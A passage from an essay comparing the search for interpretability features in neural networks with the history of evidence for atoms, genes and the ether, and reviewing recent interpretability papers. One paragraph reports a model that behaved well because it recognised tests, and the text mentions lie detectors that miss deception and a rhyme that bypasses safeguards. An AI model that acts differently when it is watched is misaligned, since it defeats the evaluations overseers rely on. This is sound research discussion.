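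In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure a quantity that did depend on the ether, the Earth's speed through it. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths of length L, about 11 metres, and recombined them to make a pattern of bright and dark fringes. Turning the apparatus should have shifted the pattern by 2Lv²/(λc²) fringes, where v is the Earth's speed, c the speed of light and λ the wavelength. With v at 30 kilometres per second and λ at 0.55 micrometres, the predicted shift is 0.4 of a fringe, but they found a shift of less than 0.02.

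The agreement on wavelengths therefore supported the waves but not the medium. We can apply the same rule to features that we applied to Perrin's assumptions. A correct prediction supports a particular set of features only if a different set would have led to a different prediction. This rule would have kept a careful physicist from believing in the ether too firmly, though it would not have shown that the ether did not exist.

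### Cells and genes

Biologists accepted that cells exist without any quantity like Avogadro's number, N. Robert Hooke saw cells in cork in 1665, and by 1839 Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann had examined enough tissue to propose that all plants and animals consist of them. They wrongly thought that new cells formed out of fluid, much as crystals do. Biologists did not agree until the 1850s that cells come from the division of other cells, but in the meantime they did not doubt that cells existed.

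Direct observation did not settle every dispute. Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal examined nerve tissue with the same silver stain, but Golgi saw a continuous network and Cajal saw separate cells. They still disagreed in their Nobel lectures when they shared the prize in 1906. Cajal was right, but nobody saw the gaps between nerve cells clearly until the electron microscope became available.

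Genes are the more useful comparison because nobody could see them. Gregor Mendel reported in 1866 that when he crossed peas with round and wrinkled seeds, the second generation had 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. He could explain a ratio of 3 to 1 by assuming that each plant has two copies of a hereditary factor and passes on one of them at random.

In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant, who worked in Thomas Hunt Morgan's fruit-fly laboratory, used such counts to map genes. Genes on the same chromosome usually stay together from one generation to the next, but paired chromosomes sometimes swap segments, and a swap is more likely to separate genes that lie far apart. The genes for white eyes and vermilion eyes separated in 29.7% of cases, and those for vermilion eyes and miniature wings in 3.0%. If genes lie in a line, the rate for white eyes and miniature wings should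 be close to either the sum of these two rates, 32.7%, or their difference, 26.7%. Sturtevant measured 33.7%, which is close to the sum. Over longer distances the sums were higher than the measured rates, which he explained by double swaps that put the genes back together.

This was a numerical prediction that could have failed, and geneticists made it decades before they knew what genes are made of. It did not persuade everyone that genes were physical things. In his Nobel lecture in 1934, Morgan said that geneticists had no agreed view on whether genes were real or fictitious, and that the answer made no difference to their experiments. The first strong evidence that genes are made of DNA came ten years later.

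The gene then turned out to have parts. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer mapped mutations in a virus that infects bacteria, and found that mutations and exchanges of genetic material could occur at many places within one gene. Geneticists kept the gene as a unit of function. So the splitting of latents in larger dictionaries does not rule out features, but nobody has mapped the pieces of a latent the way Benzer mapped the distances between the pieces of a gene.

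### The no-miracles argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that there may be no clear test of whether a feature is real. They rely instead on a traditional argument for scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth.

Neural networks make accurate predictions about new data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this would be a miracle if the networks' internal representations did not correspond at least roughly to things in the world. They conclude that a network must contain a real explanation of its own behaviour. When researchers propose an explanation that predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations represent what the researchers think they do, it would be another miracle for the explanation to be badly wrong.

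They take their conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For a direction to represent dogs, the activations along it must carry information about whether a text mentions a dog, and the network must use that information. The direction must also be able to misrepresent. If researchers add it to the activation for a text about cats, the network should tend to treat the text as mentioning a dog.

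This is much stricter than requiring the right output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count the modular addition circuit as a success, but admit that a model's performance changes noticeably when researchers substitute some other explanations for part of its computation.

One obvious objection is the ether. Another is that a network may well contain a definite mechanism, but this doesn't make it more likely that researchers have described it correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the true explanation is unique, which an explanation's success cannot show. The exhaustive search of small XOR networks found many explanations that fitted both the activations and the outputs.

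A success is also less surprising the more explanations the researchers tried. If a wrong explanation has a 1% chance of passing a test and researchers try 200 wrong ones, they should expect two to pass. This is a serious problem when there are millions of latents to choose from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the significance levels in practical tests may be much too weak to justify belief. Their argument is most convincing when researchers fix the explanation first and then predict something new, as Sturtevant could with his line of genes.

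### Laws for whole networks

Simon and colleagues want the study of neural networks to become more like physics. They propose a "mechanics" of learning that would derive quantitative predictions from how training works and check them with simple, repeatable measurements. They describe mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. They think the two fields could help each other, as physics and biology do, and don't want to replace interpretability.

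The best reason to want such a theory is that interpretability researchers might be able to derive from it what they currently have to assume. Simon and colleagues list four common assumptions: that features are directions, that features and circuits occupy particular parts of a network, that only a few matter for any one input, and that complex computations are combinations of simpler ones. With a theory of training, researchers could work out when each of these holds. If they could also use it to calculate from the statistics of a text which directions a network should learn, they would then have predictions to compare with the directions in their dictionaries.

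A numerical standard would also work for features that nobody can name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that a network might rely on "alien concepts" that no human could understand. A latent with no sensible label would fail a test of interpretability, but a theory could still predict its strength and the effect of removing it.

The most interesting features are about meaning, which makes them hard to predict numerically. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanics of learning would by itself be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, and they note that it is hard to write down a function that tells pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. *Interpretability through two lenses* expresses hope for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models. A commenter objected that if a one-sentence rhyme can get past a model's safeguards, a single number averaged over millions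 of parameters will never reveal the problem.

This is a good objection to using such laws for safety, but a weaker one to using them as evidence. N gave no information about what any particular molecule was doing. It mattered because the average behaviour of grains and gases would have been different without molecules, or with a different number of them. A law for networks would need to depend on features in the same way. Part of the loss halves when width doubles, but this may not depend on features, since other theories predict it too.

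### What the evidence can tell apart

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly what they are claiming, rather than to produce numbers, and then to check whether their evidence could distinguish that claim from the alternatives. For example, if researchers can predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request, they have shown that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, because an earlier part of the network might affect both the activations and the refusal. To show that the model uses the information, they need an intervention.

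Researchers sometimes cannot separate alternatives with the data they have. Suppose every positive review in a collection is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant. No analysis of those reviews could tell a feature for sentiment from a feature for topic. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers claim only what all the remaining alternatives have in common. Perrin's results fit this recommendation well, since they determined the number of molecules in a mole but not the molecules' shape.

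Such a standard would have prevented many of the overstatements in research on features, and it applies to claims that don't naturally involve a number. Its weakness is that proofs about what researchers can recover depend on assumptions about how the data arose. Joshi and colleagues accept that whether these assumptions hold for a deployed model is a practical question. Nobody knows how to check most of them for ordinary text.

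A causal standard also permits predictions as weak as "removing this direction will change the output". Requiring a prediction of how large the change will be makes the same experiment a stricter test, so the causal and numerical standards work better together.

### Judging features by their usefulness

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that has largely given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he argued for judging research by its results on objective tasks connected to safety. The team set out its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

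The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well because of it. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a complete list of the model's features, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

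The DeepMind team's experience is the best argument for its position. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, largely trying to reduce the reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. Its researchers now say they could not tell what a lower error meant. They learned far more from testing specific predictions, such as that classifiers built on latents would work better on unfamiliar data. Most of these predictions turned out to be false. The researchers still consider sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

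In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compares fixes that work for unknown reasons to repairing software by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears, with no idea when it will return. Gao thinks a real understanding of a model would be more likely to carry over to later models, or at least to give warning before a method stopped working. But he says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures of understanding he and his colleagues can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. A commenter doubted that full understanding was possible, because AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail.

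*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that when researchers have to beat simpler methods on a task, only work that does so survives, whether or not it led to any understanding. The DeepMind team recognises a version of this danger. A lie detector that detects lies only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and miss any serious deception.

Usefulness is a poor guide to what exists. In 1824 Sadi Carnot found the correct principle limiting the efficiency of heat engines while treating heat as a nonexistent fluid called caloric. Atoms do exist, but knowing N would not have helped a chemist in 1908 make a better dye. The DeepMind team can accept this because it isn't trying to establish which features are real. It also allows a falsifiable prediction to count as a task, so its approach is compatible with a numerical standard as long as the prediction concerns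 something that matters for safety.

### Whether features are the right units

Lewis Smith, a member of the same team writing in a personal capacity, raises a more basic doubt in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith accepts that there is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions. The strong hypothesis is that a network's whole computation consists of such directions acting on one another, each with a meaning people can understand separately. The evidence for the weaker claim does little to support the strong hypothesis, because researchers have mostly collected examples that fit.

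A computer program may use a variable to count how many times a loop has run. This counter is essential but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at the inputs that gave it a high value would probably not work out what it was. A neural network could have similar variables, and researchers who judge latents by the texts that activate them would tend to misread these variables or dismiss them as uninterpretable.

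Smith also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program might move its knights correctly because of many separate routines, none of which represents the rule. DeepMind's AlphaZero chooses some moves because a long search through possible continuations favoured them, and the reason may not be represented anywhere in the system. If language models work partly like this, circuits are more fundamental than features, which are only by-products of some circuits. A complete list of features would then miss part of what the model can do.

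The chess example is weak because AlphaZero's search is ordinary program code outside the neural network. Smith says that finding a literal tree search in a language model's weights would be fairly surprising, and offers the example only to prove that such cases are possible. One can also defend the strong hypothesis as a good working assumption because it is easy to contradict. Researchers have already found circular representations, such as those for the days of the week, that do not fit the idea that every feature is a single direction. They can widen the definition of a feature to include these, but if they do this every time, no result will count against features.

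Better numerical predictions would not directly answer Smith. Perrin's measurements showed that matter consists of molecules, but not that everything in physics does. Likewise, a successful prediction about one set of features shows nothing about the parts of the computation it leaves out. To do that, researchers would have to show how much of a network's behaviour they could predict from features alone, and for large language models a substantial share is still unexplained.

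### One constant or many

Avogadro's number, N, is the same for oxygen, radium and resin, so if two laboratories obtained different values, at least one had made a mistake. But two language models may have different features, so laboratories studying different models could disagree and both be right. Researchers therefore can't rely on the simplest form of concordance, in which everyone measures the same constant.

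There is some evidence that different networks learn similar things. *Interpretability through two lenses* cites findings that researchers can match one network's representations to another's with linear maps. But such a match is not enough to show that the networks share features, because it relates whole activation spaces, and each space is compatible with many sets of directions.

Geneticists did not need a universal constant. Fruit flies and maize have different genes at different distances, so a map made for one is useless for the other. But the rules for making a map are the same, and a geneticist could check any map by measuring the same distances another way. Researchers could treat features similarly by comparing several measurements within one model and looking across models for common relations, like the ratio of 2 between output and input phases in modular addition. Simon and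 colleagues find such regularities encouraging because what many systems share should have a simpler explanation than any one of those systems.

### Exact measurements

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare an interpretability researcher to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. This access should make the standard for features higher in one respect, because researchers can't attribute a wrong prediction to measurement error. Perrin's best early value of Avogadro's number was 17% too high, and physicists could reasonably blame the experiment. If a formula for a network's activations is 17% off, the researchers may have sampled unrepresentative inputs or fitted a curve badly, but otherwise the formula is wrong or leaves something out.

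Anyone can predict a network's output exactly by running the network, so perfect prediction is worthless by itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a record of every step is formally a proof of the result. Such a record explains almost nothing, because it is as complicated as the computation. Physicists in 1908, by contrast, could not calculate the heights of resin grains without a theory. A numerical standard for features therefore has to account for how much information goes into a prediction as well as how accurate it is. By this standard, the five-number formula for modular addition is impressive, but a dictionary of millions of latents that predicted the same scores equally well would not be.

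Researchers can also train as many new networks as they can afford, so they can write down a prediction and then train a new network to test it. Few sciences can test their theories so cleanly, and interpretability researchers therefore have less excuse for relying on explanations that they fitted afterwards.

### Pictures of atoms

In 1955 Erwin Müller and Kanwar Bahadur, at Pennsylvania State University, saw individual atoms with a field ion microscope. They put a high positive voltage on a very fine tungsten needle surrounded by a little helium. The electric field is strongest just above atoms that stick out from the needle's tip, where it pulls electrons off the helium atoms. The resulting ions spread out as they fly to a screen, so the pattern of light spots they make there is about a million times larger than the arrangement of atoms on the tip.

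By then hardly anyone doubted that atoms were real. The pictures were still valuable because they showed atoms in the arrangement that X-ray measurements had already implied, and they would have been very hard to explain if the X-ray results had been wrong. They were also less direct than they seem, because each spot marks where helium ions landed, and it takes a theory of how the ions formed and travelled to infer a tungsten atom at the other end of their path. In 1989 researchers at IBM went further and moved individual xenon atoms across a metal surface.

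It is unclear what the equivalent picture of a feature would be. Researchers can already read and change every number in a network, and there is no smaller scale at which a feature might become visible. Simon and colleagues say that nothing about the learning process is hidden, so the central challenge in understanding deep learning is its complexity. Latents cannot serve as the picture, because researchers already assume sparse directions in order to find them. Circuits from specially trained sparse models may not serve either, because ordinary models may lack them.
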